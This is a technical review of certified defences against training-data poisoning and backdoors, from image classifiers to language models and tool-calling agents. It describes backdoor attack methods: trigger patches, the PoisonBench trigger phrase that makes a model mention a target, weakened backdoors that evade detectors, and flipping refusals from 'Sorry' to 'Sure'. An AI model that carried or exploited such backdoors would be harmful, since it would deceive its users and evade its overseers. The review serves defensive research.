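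More noise gives stronger certificates because it makes an altered input harder to distinguish from an unaltered one. Suppose each pixel is black or white, there are two classes, the training data are clean and the trigger is a single pixel. If the noise flips each pixel with 20% probability, some noisy images are four times as likely to come from the original image as from the triggered one, since 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. BagFlip's method then certifies a prediction only if the winning class gets more than 87.5% of the votes. If the probability is only 5%, the ratio is 19 and the threshold rises to 97.4%. Poisoned training data would raise both thresholds.

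The higher level of noise works on MNIST because a digit remains readable when a fifth of its pixels change. On CIFAR-10 and EMBER, Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the noise to 5% to keep BagFlip's accuracy on clean data, which left it with low certified accuracy. EMBER is a collection of 800,000 software files for training and testing malware detectors. Each file is a list of 2,351 features, such as the number of sections in the program, and random changes to these features destroy much of the information a detector needs.

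They compared BagFlip with PECAN for triggers that alter one pixel or one feature. PECAN had a higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and EMBER at every poisoning budget they tested, with similar accuracy on clean data. On MNIST the result depended on the number of parts:

- With 600 parts, PECAN was ahead until the attacker had altered 0.23% of the training images, or 138 images.
- With 1,200 parts, it was ahead up to 0.42%, or 252 images.
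- With 3,000 parts, which gave the same clean accuracy as BagFlip, it was ahead throughout.

PECAN's guarantee is also broader, since it covers poisoned examples with any content, while BagFlip's certificates in this comparison cover only one altered feature per poisoned example. BagFlip's certified accuracy was zero for the larger patches that Zhang and colleagues used in their *BadNets* tests.

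PECAN also certifies faster, in seconds, because it computes the radius from the vote counts with a simple formula. BagFlip has no such formula, and on MNIST it needed eight hours to prepare a table of radii. The defender prepares this table only once, then looks up the radius for each new image. But BagFlip, like other randomized methods, requires the defender to train new models after a certain number of predictions.

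Covering triggers still greatly reduces the share of inputs that can be certified. Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on EMBER with 3,000 parts, a budget of 1,200 changes and triggers of up to three features. It certified 42.4% of the unaltered test files, whereas DPA, which doesn't protect against triggers, certified 79.1%. PECAN classified 89.2% of the files correctly when it did not have to certify its answers, so most of the files it failed to certify were still classified correctly.

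### The results side by side

The table gives certified accuracy for comparable settings. A dash means no exact figure for clean accuracy is available. Percentages in the budget column are shares of the training data.

| Defence | Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy | Poisoning budget | Certified accuracy | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA (2020) | MNIST | 1,200 | 95.8% | 300 changes (0.5%) | 77.1% | Any data changes, no trigger |
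| Finite Aggregation (2022) | MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 300 changes (0.5%) | 80.2% | Any data changes, no trigger |
| Run-off, 16 networks per part (2023) | MNIST | 1,200 | – | 300 changes (0.5%) | 81.8% | Any data changes, no trigger |
| Bagging (2021) | MNIST | 1,000 random samples | – | 100 replacements (0.17%) | 91.1% | Any data changes, no trigger |
| DPA (2020) | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 10 changes (0.02%) | 46.4% | Any data changes, no trigger |
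| Finite Aggregation (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.4% | 10 changes (0.02%) | 50.3% | Any data changes, no trigger |
| Run-off, 16 networks per part (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 50 | – | 10 changes (0.02%) | 52.7% | Any data changes, no trigger |
| DPA (2020) | Traffic signs | 50 | 88.8% | 10 changes (0.03%) | 74.2% | Any data changes, no trigger |
| Finite Aggregation (2022) | Traffic signs | 50 | 88.6% | 10 changes (0.03%) | 76.3% | Any data changes, no trigger |
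| Run-off, 16 networks per part (2023) | Traffic signs | 50 | – | 10 changes (0.03%) | 77.8% | Any data changes, no trigger |
| DPA for labels (2020) | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 false labels (0.8%) | 50% | **Labels only** |
| EnsembleCert (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 10 | – | 219 false labels (0.4%) | Half of the correct predictions | **Labels only** |
| PECAN (2024 version) | EMBER | 3,000 | 89.2% | 1,200 changes (0.2%) | 42.4% | **Any data changes and triggers of up to three features** |

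For Finite Aggregation, the number of parts is *k*, and *d* is 32. The training data for the PECAN result contained a backdoor attack, but the test files had no trigger.

In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still described DPA, Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election, which date from 2020 to 2023, as the state of the art in certified defence against general poisoning.

On CIFAR-10, the budgets these methods can cover are small compared with the attacks researchers use in tests. Poisoning 0.2% of the images, the share in the MNIST backdoor test described earlier, would mean altering 100 photographs, which counts as 200 changes. An ensemble with 250 parts cannot certify any prediction against more than 125 changes, and Rezaei and colleagues report a best certified accuracy of 15% for it at a budget of 60. A budget of 200 would require at least 400 parts with about 125 photographs each. Base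 models trained on 200 photographs are right only 35% of the time, so those trained on 125 would probably do worse.

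## What experiments with real attacks show

Experiments with real attacks can measure things that certificates don't, such as how often a defence abstains under attack and how well it works when more data is poisoned than its proof covers. Researchers have run such experiments on PECAN, TextGuard and DPA.

### PECAN against patches and malware triggers

Zhang and colleagues attacked three classifiers. The poisoned training examples kept their correct labels in every case.

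- The first classifier separates aeroplanes from birds, using a subset of CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training images. The attack put a patch of eight by eight pixels on 20 training images, with the aim of making birds come out as aeroplanes. PECAN used 100 parts.
- The second reads MNIST digits. The attack put small patches on 120 of the 60,000 training images, to turn the digits 1 to 9 into "0". PECAN used 600 parts.
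- The third detects malware in EMBER. The attack changed up to three features in 600 of the 600,000 training files, to make malware with the same feature values look harmless. PECAN used 3,000 parts.

The table compares PECAN with an undefended network trained on the same poisoned data.

| Dataset | Defence | Attack success rate | Correct, with trigger | Abstained, with trigger | Correct, clean test set | Abstained, clean test set |
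|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset | None | 95.54% | 4.46% | – | 89.74% | – |
| CIFAR-10 subset | PECAN | 0.87% | 22.86% | 77.27% | 69.60% | 23.95% |
| MNIST | None | 84.93% | 15.07% | – | 92.61% | – |
| MNIST | PECAN | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 74.92% | 20.31% |
| EMBER | None | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | 98.37% | – |
| EMBER | PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% | 56.42% |

On the two image datasets, the average attack success rate fell from 90.24% to 0.67%. On malware it fell from about 67% to 2.19%.

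PECAN did best on the digits, where it classified most of the triggered images correctly. On the other two datasets it mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions. It recognised slightly fewer of the triggered malware files than the undefended network did.

### What the abstentions cost

Out of 1,000 malware files with the trigger, the undefended detector would let 672 through and catch 328. PECAN would let 22 through, catch 295 and leave 683 undecided. This is a large improvement if an analyst can examine the undecided files. But PECAN would also leave 564 of every 1,000 files in the clean test set undecided, so the analyst would have to examine more than half of all files even when nobody is using the trigger.

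The high abstention rates follow from the size of the budget. The 600 altered files count as 1,200 changes, so the radius must be at least 1,200. With 3,000 base models and two classes, this requires 2,700 certified votes for the same answer. In all three tests, including the two image attacks, a budget that covers the attack equals 40% of the number of parts, and no certificate can exceed 50% of that number.

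When PECAN was not allowed to abstain, the success rate of attacks against it on malware was 25.47%. About a third of its abstentions had therefore prevented a wrong answer, and the rest had withheld a correct one.

The best empirical defence in the malware test was Isolation Forest, which removes unusual-looking examples before training. It had an attack success rate of 28.74%. It removed 73,961 files, but only 146 of the 600 poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PECAN outperforms it even without abstaining, but the evidence for this is weak. Isolation Forest's rate is an average over five runs with a standard error of 8.71 percentage points, while PECAN ran only once, so the difference of about three points could easily be chance. Isolation Forest was also more accurate on clean files, at 94.16% against PECAN's 89.15%.

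For images, the best comparison is Friendly Noise, an empirical defence that never abstains. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 subset succeeded against it 16.74% of the time, far more often than against PECAN, but it classified 83.26% of the triggered photographs correctly, compared with 22.86% for PECAN. Which defence is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### PECAN compared with other certified defences

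PECAN combines voting with evasion certificates, and neither was as effective alone. On the CIFAR-10 subset, DPA, which uses only voting, had an attack success rate of 6.21%. PatchGuard++, which protects a single network against patches, made predictions for only about 2% of the triggered photographs, and most of those were wrong. On malware, a single network with evasion certificates abstained about as often as PECAN, but 19% of its predictions were wrong, compared with 7% for PECAN.

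With a trigger of only one feature, DPA did worse than no defence, misclassifying 25.15% of the triggered malware compared with 15.75% for the undefended network. This was because its base models were less accurate; DPA also misclassified 14.28% of the clean test files. PECAN misclassified 3.82% of the triggered malware and abstained on 46.74%.

FPA, which divides the features instead of the examples, did better than PECAN on malware. It had an attack success rate of 0.72%, abstained slightly less often and classified 76.41% of the clean files correctly. A fixed trigger of three features suits FPA because it can affect at most three base models. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the attack with three different triggers, which together used nine features. FPA needed 23 base models instead of 8, and its accuracy on triggered malware fell from 34.28% to 13.07%, while PECAN's was 36.74%.

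### How a certified defence can have a success rate above zero

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one that has a sufficient radius. PECAN's theorem rules this out for attacks within its limits, so their success rate should be exactly 0%.

The published figures do not match the definition. In almost every row of the results, the attack success rate, the accuracy and the abstention rate add up to 100%, leaving no share for inputs that the ensemble would have misclassified anyway. PECAN's row for the CIFAR-10 subset adds up to 101%, probably because of a misprint. Zhang and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 1.14% for PECAN on the clean EMBER test set, where no input has a trigger and the rate as defined must be zero. They seem to have counted every wrong answer with a sufficient radius as a successful attack.

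The malware attack stayed within the limits of the certificates, so the 2.19% should all be ordinary mistakes that an ensemble trained on clean data would have made even without the trigger.

This conclusion does not hold for MNIST, because the threshold used there switched off PECAN's protection against the trigger. Some of the wrong answers could therefore be cases in which the trigger alone misled the ensemble. For the CIFAR-10 subset, the threshold was 0.99, just below the value of 1 that switches the protection off. Zhang and colleagues chose both values to maximise the difference between accuracy and attack success rate, which a real defender could not do without knowing the attack.

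### TextGuard against three attacks on text

Pei and colleagues tested TextGuard on film reviews, on toxic and ordinary messages, and on news articles. They used three attacks. One inserts a trigger word, another inserts a fixed sentence, and the third rewrites the text in a particular sentence structure. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training texts and gave them false labels, or poisoned 20% and kept the correct labels.

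The tests used the variant of TextGuard that is more accurate but has no guarantee. It divides only suspicious words among the groups. To find them, the defender first trains an ordinary classifier, then measures how much removing each word from a training text changes the classifier's internal representation of that text. A word is suspicious if it is among the five most influential words in at least 10 or 20 texts, depending on the dataset. All other words go to every base model, so a trigger word that this search misses can affect the whole ensemble.

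The table gives the attack success rates for poisoned texts with false labels. The fourth column shows the lowest rate among five empirical defences, and the defence that achieved it varies.

| Dataset | Trigger | No defence | Best empirical defence | TextGuard variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Word | 100% | 15.8% | 15.7% |
| Film reviews | Sentence | 100% | 27.2% | 19.1% |
| Film reviews | Structure | 89.1% | 53.8% | 35.4% |
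| Toxic messages | Word | 99.8% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| Toxic messages | Sentence | 100% | 68.3% | 10.4% |
| Toxic messages | Structure | 98.2% | 58.2% | 44.2% |
| News articles | Word | 100% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| News articles | Sentence | 100% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| News articles | Structure | 99.8% | 99.6% | 33.0% |

Including the tests with correct labels, TextGuard had the lowest rate in 14 of 18 cases. It never abstains, and it lowered accuracy on clean texts by less than five percentage points.

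The attack that used sentence structure as its trigger was the hardest to stop. On the toxic messages, its success rate rose from 44.2% to 60.6% when the share of poisoned texts rose from 10% to 30%. The attack uses a text generator that may also add or delete words, so it does not stay within the limits TextGuard's theorem sets for structural changes.

Pei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how TextGuard works and chooses three trigger words that fall into three different groups. On the toxic messages, this raised the attack success rate from 9.7% to 23.2% with false labels, and from 8.7% to 12.7% with correct ones.

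### Why voting helps beyond the certificate

Wang and Feizi tested DPA against attacks much larger than its certificates cover. In their 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, they put a black square, either 16 pixels wide or a single pixel, in the centre of randomly chosen training images. They relabelled these images as one target class, then added the square to all 50,000 test images and counted how many the ensemble assigned to that class.

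The experiments compared a single network with ensembles of 3 to 16 base models. An ensemble of 16 can have a certified radius of at most 8 changes. This covers four images that each have a new patch and a new label, but the smallest attack poisoned 32 images.

| Poisoned images | Average per part, with 16 parts | Large square, single network | Large square, 16 base models | One pixel, single network | One pixel, 16 base models |
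|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 4 | 85.2% | 56.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 8 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 24 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 80 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 240 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

The proof assumes the worst case, which explains why an ensemble can withstand more poisoning than its certificate covers, but not why it resists an attack better than a single network. If the attacker poisons 0.1% of the images at random, about 0.1% of each part is poisoned too. Each base model then trains on about the same proportion of poisoned images as the single network, so one might expect it to learn the backdoor equally well.

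Wang and Feizi's explanation is "poisoning overfitting", which they define as a fall in the attack success rate when the training set shrinks but the percentage of poisoned examples stays the same. A base model trained on 80 poisoned images may memorise them without learning the general rule that a black pixel means the target class, in which case the attack fails on new images. A network trained on all 1,281 poisoned images has more examples to learn the rule from.

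This benefit depends on the attack. The large square is so easy to learn that 24 poisoned images per part are enough to teach it, so voting makes almost no difference. If an attack worked equally well at any training set size, partitioning would give no protection beyond the certificate. Wang and Feizi suggest that attackers could design such attacks.

The attack's success also depends on more than the number of poisoned images in each part. With the large square, 32 poisoned images among 1.28 million gave a success rate of 70.3% against the single network. When the attacker used 384 poisoned images against the ensemble of 16, each part held only about 24, yet the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time. Those 24 images made up a much larger share of each base model's training data than the 32 did of the single network's.

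The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of overfitting, because the base models were also smaller than the single network. With 16 parts, their layers were a quarter as wide, and smaller networks may be worse at learning a one-pixel trigger. A better test would train the same network on datasets of different sizes with the same percentage of poisoned images. The low attack success rates also came with the large loss of accuracy described earlier.

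### How much a measured success rate can show

A low attack success rate is stronger evidence for a defence if the attack was a serious attempt to defeat it. Abad and colleagues found many weaknesses in how researchers test backdoor defences. About 73% of the defences in their review were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Few tests used poisoned examples with correct labels or triggers that are hard to see.

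Abad and colleagues also showed that a single run can be misleading. They ran the same patch attack ten times against each of several defences on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of those tested. They recommend repeating runs and reporting each defence's results when there is no attack.

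Their own tests did not include any partitioned ensembles, so the failures they found do not show that PECAN or TextGuard would fail too. They also used every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some look worse than they are. But their criteria are useful for judging the experiments above:

- The PECAN tests used attacks with correct labels and reported results on clean data. They relied on two attack methods, from 2017 and 2021, and on fairly easy image datasets. Zhang and colleagues ran PECAN only once, on the grounds that ensembles vary little between runs, and did not try an attack designed to defeat it.
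- The TextGuard tests covered more attacks and included one that exploits knowledge of the defence. That attacker chose trigger words from different groups but did not try to hide them from the search for suspicious words.
- Wang and Feizi used a much larger dataset, but only simple patches on randomly chosen images. An attacker who knew the hash could try to concentrate the poisoned images in just over half of the parts.

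A backdoor's average success rate can understate the danger, even when it is measured accurately. In August 2026, Riaz and Yu studied attackers who weaken a backdoor so that its trigger works on only a small share of inputs. The attacker supplies the finished model, keeps a copy, uses the copy to find inputs on which the trigger works, and submits only those. Four detection methods detected the ordinary backdoors but classified the weakened ones as clean.

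Riaz and Yu also found that the weakened models remained easy to manipulate. When the trigger alone failed, an automated search found a small further change that produced the target label in about two steps, compared with about 30 for ordinary inputs to a clean model. They did not report how many steps a triggered input to a clean model would take, so part of the difference may come from the trigger itself rather than the backdoor.

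This attack is outside the setting of PECAN and TextGuard, where the defender trains the model, and Riaz and Yu did not test voting ensembles. But their point about averages applies to any defence. A defence that holds an attack to a 2% success rate over a test set may offer little protection against an attacker who can search for one input that works. However, if the attack stays within the limits covered by a prediction's certificate, no search can change that prediction.

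### The gap between observed success and the certified limit

Pei and colleagues report both observed attack success and certified accuracy for the toxic messages. The table uses their figures for poisoned texts with correct labels. The observed rates come from the attacker who knows how TextGuard works, and the limits come from the collective certificate.

| Words in the trigger | Observed attack success rate | Certified limit |
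|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 84.7% |

Part of this gap exists because the two columns describe different versions of TextGuard. The observed rates are for the more accurate version, which has no guarantee, while the limits are for the certified version. Even without a trigger, the certified version misclassifies 17.1% of the toxic-message test inputs, which is more than the highest observed attack success rate in the table. Measuring the gap properly would require attacking the certified version.

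The rest of the gap may be due to weak attacks, a loose proof or both. The attacker tried only one way of exploiting the defence, and a better attack might succeed much more often. The proof assumes that a trigger word gives the attacker full control of a base model's vote on every text, which may rarely be true.

Stronger attacks and tighter proofs would each narrow the gap. Pei and colleagues made some progress on both by choosing trigger words from different groups and certifying all the test texts together.

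## Certificates for language models that generate text

The classifiers tested above all choose from a short list of labels, whereas a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker adapted partitioned ensembles to language models, with certificates for single tokens, longer passages and several answers at once.

### Why a certificate for one label is not enough

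A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands based on all the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen. A partitioned ensemble can do the same by voting on each token. The first vote is ordinary classification with the vocabulary as its labels, so the DPA radius applies to it.

The second vote also depends on the first token, which the base models take as input. Suppose the answer to a chemistry question begins with "Add", and poisoning changes this to "Pipette". The base models then continue from "Pipette", so the votes that the defender counted after "Add" no longer apply. If two changes to the training data can alter the first token, a radius of 9 for the second gives little protection.

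The defender could avoid this problem by treating each complete answer as one label. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. Base models trained on different data will rarely write the same one, so the votes are spread over many answers and the winner has almost no lead.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees. One is that an answer is **stable** under a poisoning budget, meaning that no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens. This guarantee suits answers in which every detail matters, such as a recipe in which 2.2 grams of a chemical instead of 2.3 would be an error.

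For most answers, stability is stricter than necessary. "You should clean the surface with bleach and water" and "To clean the surface, use bleach and water" differ from the first word onward, but both are safe advice. **Validity** requires only that no attack within the budget can make the ensemble produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas.

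The defender has to specify the harmful output in advance. A certificate that rules out one harmful sentence does not rule out paraphrases of it.

### How many votes the attacker must move

DPA's radius measures stability, because it covers a change to any other token. To measure validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which finds the fewest votes an attacker must change to make the harmful token win.

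Suppose 40 base models continue the text "Mix the bleach with". Of these, 18 vote for "water", 17 for "cold" and 5 for "ammonia". The attacker does best by always taking a vote from whichever token is in the lead and giving it to "ammonia":

| Votes moved | "water" | "cold" | "ammonia" | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 17 | 5 | "water" |
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 6 | "water" or "cold", by the tie rule |
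| 5 | 15 | 15 | 10 | "water" or "cold", by the tie rule |
| 8 | 14 | 13 | 13 | "water" |
| 9 | 13 | 13 | 14 | "ammonia" |

As in DPA, one change to the training data can alter at most one vote, so the attacker needs at least nine changes. The token "water" is not stable against even one change, because that change could turn a vote for "water" into a vote for "cold". The lead of "water" over "ammonia" alone would guarantee safety against only six changes. TPA guarantees it against eight because its calculation also includes the requirement that "ammonia" overtake "cold".

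The calculation can also be written as a formula. Let *v* be the target's votes and *n<sub>j</sub>* the votes for each other token *j*. To win with *v* + *m* votes, the target needs every rival to have at most *v* + *m* − 1. If ties go against the target, the attacker therefore needs the smallest *m* for which

$$\sum_{j} \max(0,\; n_j - v - m + 1) \;\le\; m$$

For *m* = 9, the rivals have 5 + 4 = 9 votes too many, exactly the number the attacker can move. For *m* = 8, they have 6 + 5 = 11 too many.

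Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula gives 14 for this example instead of 9 because it returns the target's final number of votes, including the five it already had. In their certificate for several answers, they use the same expression correctly, as the vote count at which the target draws level. Subtracting the target's initial votes corrects the radius. If their code follows the printed formula, their validity results are too high wherever the harmful token already had some votes.

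### Certificates for longer texts

To certify that a passage is stable, the defender computes a radius for each token and takes the smallest. Suppose the radii of the first four tokens are 9, 6, 7 and 2. An attacker who makes six changes cannot alter the first token, so the base models read the same text when they vote on the second. The attacker cannot alter the second token either, nor, by the same argument, the third. The first three tokens are therefore stable against six changes, but all four together are stable against only two.

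To certify validity, the defender adds the beginning of the harmful text to the prompt and checks whether the attacker could make the ensemble produce the next token of that text. For example, to rule out "Mix bleach with ammonia", the defender gives the base models the prompt followed by "Mix bleach with" and counts the votes for "ammonia". The certificate therefore doesn't depend on what the ensemble would have written by itself.

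Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius across the tokens, which is safe but stricter than necessary for an exact phrase. An attacker who wants the whole phrase must get every token right, so protecting the token with the largest radius is enough to stop them. The smallest radius gives the stronger guarantee that the attacker cannot continue the harmful text at any point.

Voting on each token is slow because all the base models must finish one token before any can start the next. A defender can instead let each base model write a phrase of, say, five tokens and hold one vote on the whole phrase, which cuts the number of voting rounds by a factor of five. This works well only if many base models write identical phrases.

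In tests with five-token phrases, the later phrases of an answer had larger radii than the earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models tended to refuse or to give stock sentences, such as an apology for being unable to help. A large radius can therefore mean that the base models agree on text with very little content.

The last kind of certificate covers several prompts together. Like the collective certificates for classifiers, it relies on the fact that the attacker must use the same poisoned dataset against all of them. Ghitu and Wicker apply it to conversations. They argue that if a user receives dangerous cleaning advice and asks "Are you sure?", the attacker succeeds only if the ensemble gives a poisoned answer both times.

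That assumption suits an attacker who needs to keep up a deception, but not one who needs only a single harmful answer, because the user may act on the first reply. The calculation also treats the prompts as a fixed list, whereas in a real conversation the first answer becomes part of the second prompt. If poisoning changes that answer, the votes counted for the second prompt may no longer apply.

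### What the attacker may change

All these certificates cover only changes to the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Every base model starts from the same pretrained model, and the proof assumes that this model is clean. A backdoor in it could affect all the votes at once.

The certificates also do not separately model an attacker's ability to add a trigger to the prompt. As with DPA on images, a radius computed on an ordinary prompt does not cover the same prompt with a trigger added. TextGuard covers trigger words, but only for classification. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems, along with attacks that work through the prompt alone.

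### Random sampling and repeatable votes

The proof by Levine and Feizi requires that unchanged training data produce the same vote. But language models usually choose tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely token. Ghitu and Wicker used temperatures of 0.25 for their stability certificates and 0.15 for validity in preference training.

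A base model that gives "water" a probability of 60% and "cold" 40% may vote differently on two occasions even if nobody has changed its training data, so the vote count would not be a valid basis for a certificate. The defender can fix this by assigning each base model a random number for each position in the text, in advance and without looking at the training data. The same model then always picks the same token when given the same text. The proof holds for any such numbers, even if the attacker knows them. A second answer generated with new numbers needs its own certificate.

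Fixing the random numbers does not remove all variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server running a language model processes requests in batches. The batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that seeding the random number generator removes the variation from sampling, but removing the variation from rounding requires software whose results do not depend on the batch.

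Close votes are the most vulnerable to this. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation on several kinds of processor and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperatures above zero, the variation could noticeably change the text. A defender who wants a strict certificate therefore also has to make the numerical calculations repeatable, both when fine-tuning the base models and when using them.

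### Certifying an agent's choice of tool

Ghitu and Wicker's largest test involves AI agents that call external tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, through a shared interface called the Model Context Protocol. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 examples, and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, on each part. They counted a call to any valid tool other than the correct one as harmful.

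The median radius was 249, and the maximum possible with 500 parts is 250. Ghitu and Wicker define the radius as the number of changes an attacker needs, so for at least half of the test prompts, no attack with up to 248 changes could redirect the call to another tool. Those 248 changes are about 0.5% of the training data, far more than the 0.02% in the CIFAR-10 comparisons above. If the radius is the smallest value across all the other tools, the error in the printed formula has little effect here, because it doesn't affect the values for tools that received no votes, and those values keep the radius close to the correct one.

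A median so close to the ceiling means almost all 500 base models chose the same tool on half of the prompts. They probably agreed because they all started from the same language model and learned little from their 100 examples. CIFAR-10 base models, which learn from scratch, disagree much more. The high radius therefore relies heavily on the assumption that the starting model is clean.

The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The radii are also calculated for prompts on which the ensemble calls the wrong tool, so at most 67% of the choices can be both correct and certified. The published comparison does not include a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it does not show how much splitting the data reduces accuracy.

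The main practical obstacle is speed. One answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the model without fine-tuning, because the 500 base models ran one after another. Running them all in parallel would cut the time to about 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware.

Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers of each base model, so the rest of the network was the same in all of them. This made the ensemble almost six times as fast, but the median radius fell to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

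### Certifying preference training

Choosing a tool is close to ordinary classification, but a second test covers free text. The models in this test learn from preference data, in which each example contains two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Ghitu and Wicker split HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, into 20 parts and trained ensembles from three language models with one to four billion parameters.

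The table shows how often the first token was certified as stable, and how many tokens from the start of the answer were stable on average. The first token can matter a lot, because some attacks get past a model's refusals by changing "Sorry" to "Sure".

| Model | Voting rule | First token stable, 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes | Stable tokens, 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
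| OLMo-1B | Plain | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

Run-Off Election, the second vote between the top two candidates, helped much more here than on images. Even so, only about eight tokens stayed stable under a single change, fewer than in a typical sentence. With nine changes, the average was about one token or less. With 20 parts, no certificate can cover more than ten changes, so covering more would require more parts and a slower ensemble.

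To test validity, Ghitu and Wicker used the more helpful but potentially unsafe answer to each prompt as the harmful text. TPA certified that an attacker who made one change could not make the model continue this text at any of its first 20 to 25 tokens, on average. With nine changes, the average fell to between 8 and 9 tokens, and the share of prompts with a certified first token fell to 54.8% for OLMo-1B, 26.2% for Gemma2-2B and 38.6% for Qwen1.5-4B.

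These figures may be too high because of the error in the printed formula. The certified share was between 99% and 100% for budgets of one and three changes, which would mean that the ensemble's first token almost never matched that of the unsafe answer, although both could easily begin with a common word such as "I".

The results for certifying 100 prompts together are even harder to accept. With nine changes, joint certification raised the three shares to 99.0%, 95.5% and 92.6%. For stability, joint certification with the same budget gained less than one percentage point, and two of the three models did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues had also found that joint certificates help less as the budget grows.

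One possible explanation is a reversed condition in the published optimisation program. Ghitu and Wicker correctly explain that the attacker gains nothing by controlling base models that already vote for the harmful token. As printed, however, the program lets the attacker control only those base models. If the code contains the same mistake, the calculation gives the attacker almost no power. The joint validity figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

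### What happened under a real attack

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked ensembles of 20 base models, using a method that Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) developed for *PoisonBench*, a set of tests for poisoned preference data. The attacker adds the trigger "What do you think?" to a prompt and has another language model work a name or topic, such as "Tesla", into the preferred answer. Success is the share of triggered answers that mention the target, minus the share for a model trained on clean data. The attack success rates given earlier do not subtract a clean-model rate.

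The attack poisoned about 10% of the preference data. The table compares the ensemble with a single model trained on all the data, both at a temperature of 0.8.

| Target | OLMo-1B, single | OLMo-1B, ensemble | Gemma2-2B, single | Gemma2-2B, ensemble | Qwen1.5-4B, single | Qwen1.5-4B, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 15.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 40.5% | 2.9% |
| Trump | 47.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 32.3% | 1.5% |
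| Starbucks | 37.1% | 3.0% | 8.4% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Tesla | 48.9% | 5.73% | 13.3% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 1.9% |

The ensemble did better in every case. It reduced the strongest attack, "Tesla" on OLMo-1B, from 48.9% to 5.73%. In that case, the poisoned single model's rate of mentions also differed from the clean model's by 26 percentage points on prompts without the trigger. A user could have noticed this difference, so the backdoor was not well hidden.

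The certificates cannot explain the improvement, because they cover at most nine changes and the attack altered about 16,000 training pairs, a tenth of the 160,800 that Fu and colleagues report for HH-RLHF. If the poisoned pairs are spread at random, each of the 20 parts contains about 800 of them, so the attacker controls every vote in the worst case that the proof assumes.

The reason may be the "poisoning overfitting" that Wang and Feizi describe, in which a base model trained on less data does not learn the backdoor as a general rule. Voting may also help, because the poisoned answers mention Tesla in different places and in different words, so the base models may rarely choose the name at the same point in an answer. An attacker who always used the same opening sentence might be more successful.

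The single model also trained for longer, 5,000 steps against 250 for each base model, so that the base models together trained for as many steps as the single model. Testing one base model by itself would show how much of the drop comes from the shorter training on less data and how much from the vote.

Ghitu and Wicker's attack test covers only the preference stage of training, and results might also be worse for a different stage. Fu and colleagues found that their attack was much stronger when they poisoned the earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For the language model Phi-2, the attack's average success rate rose from 3.6% to 86.4%.

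### Agreement between models without a vote

Other methods also rely on agreement between models but do not count votes. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a guarantee that allows for random sampling from the start. The defender has *k* models, assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, and chooses a number of rounds, *R*:

1. In each round, the defender picks a model at random and lets it write a complete answer.
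2. Every model reports the probability with which it would have written that answer.
3. The defender accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest figures divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If no answer passes in *R* rounds, the system abstains.

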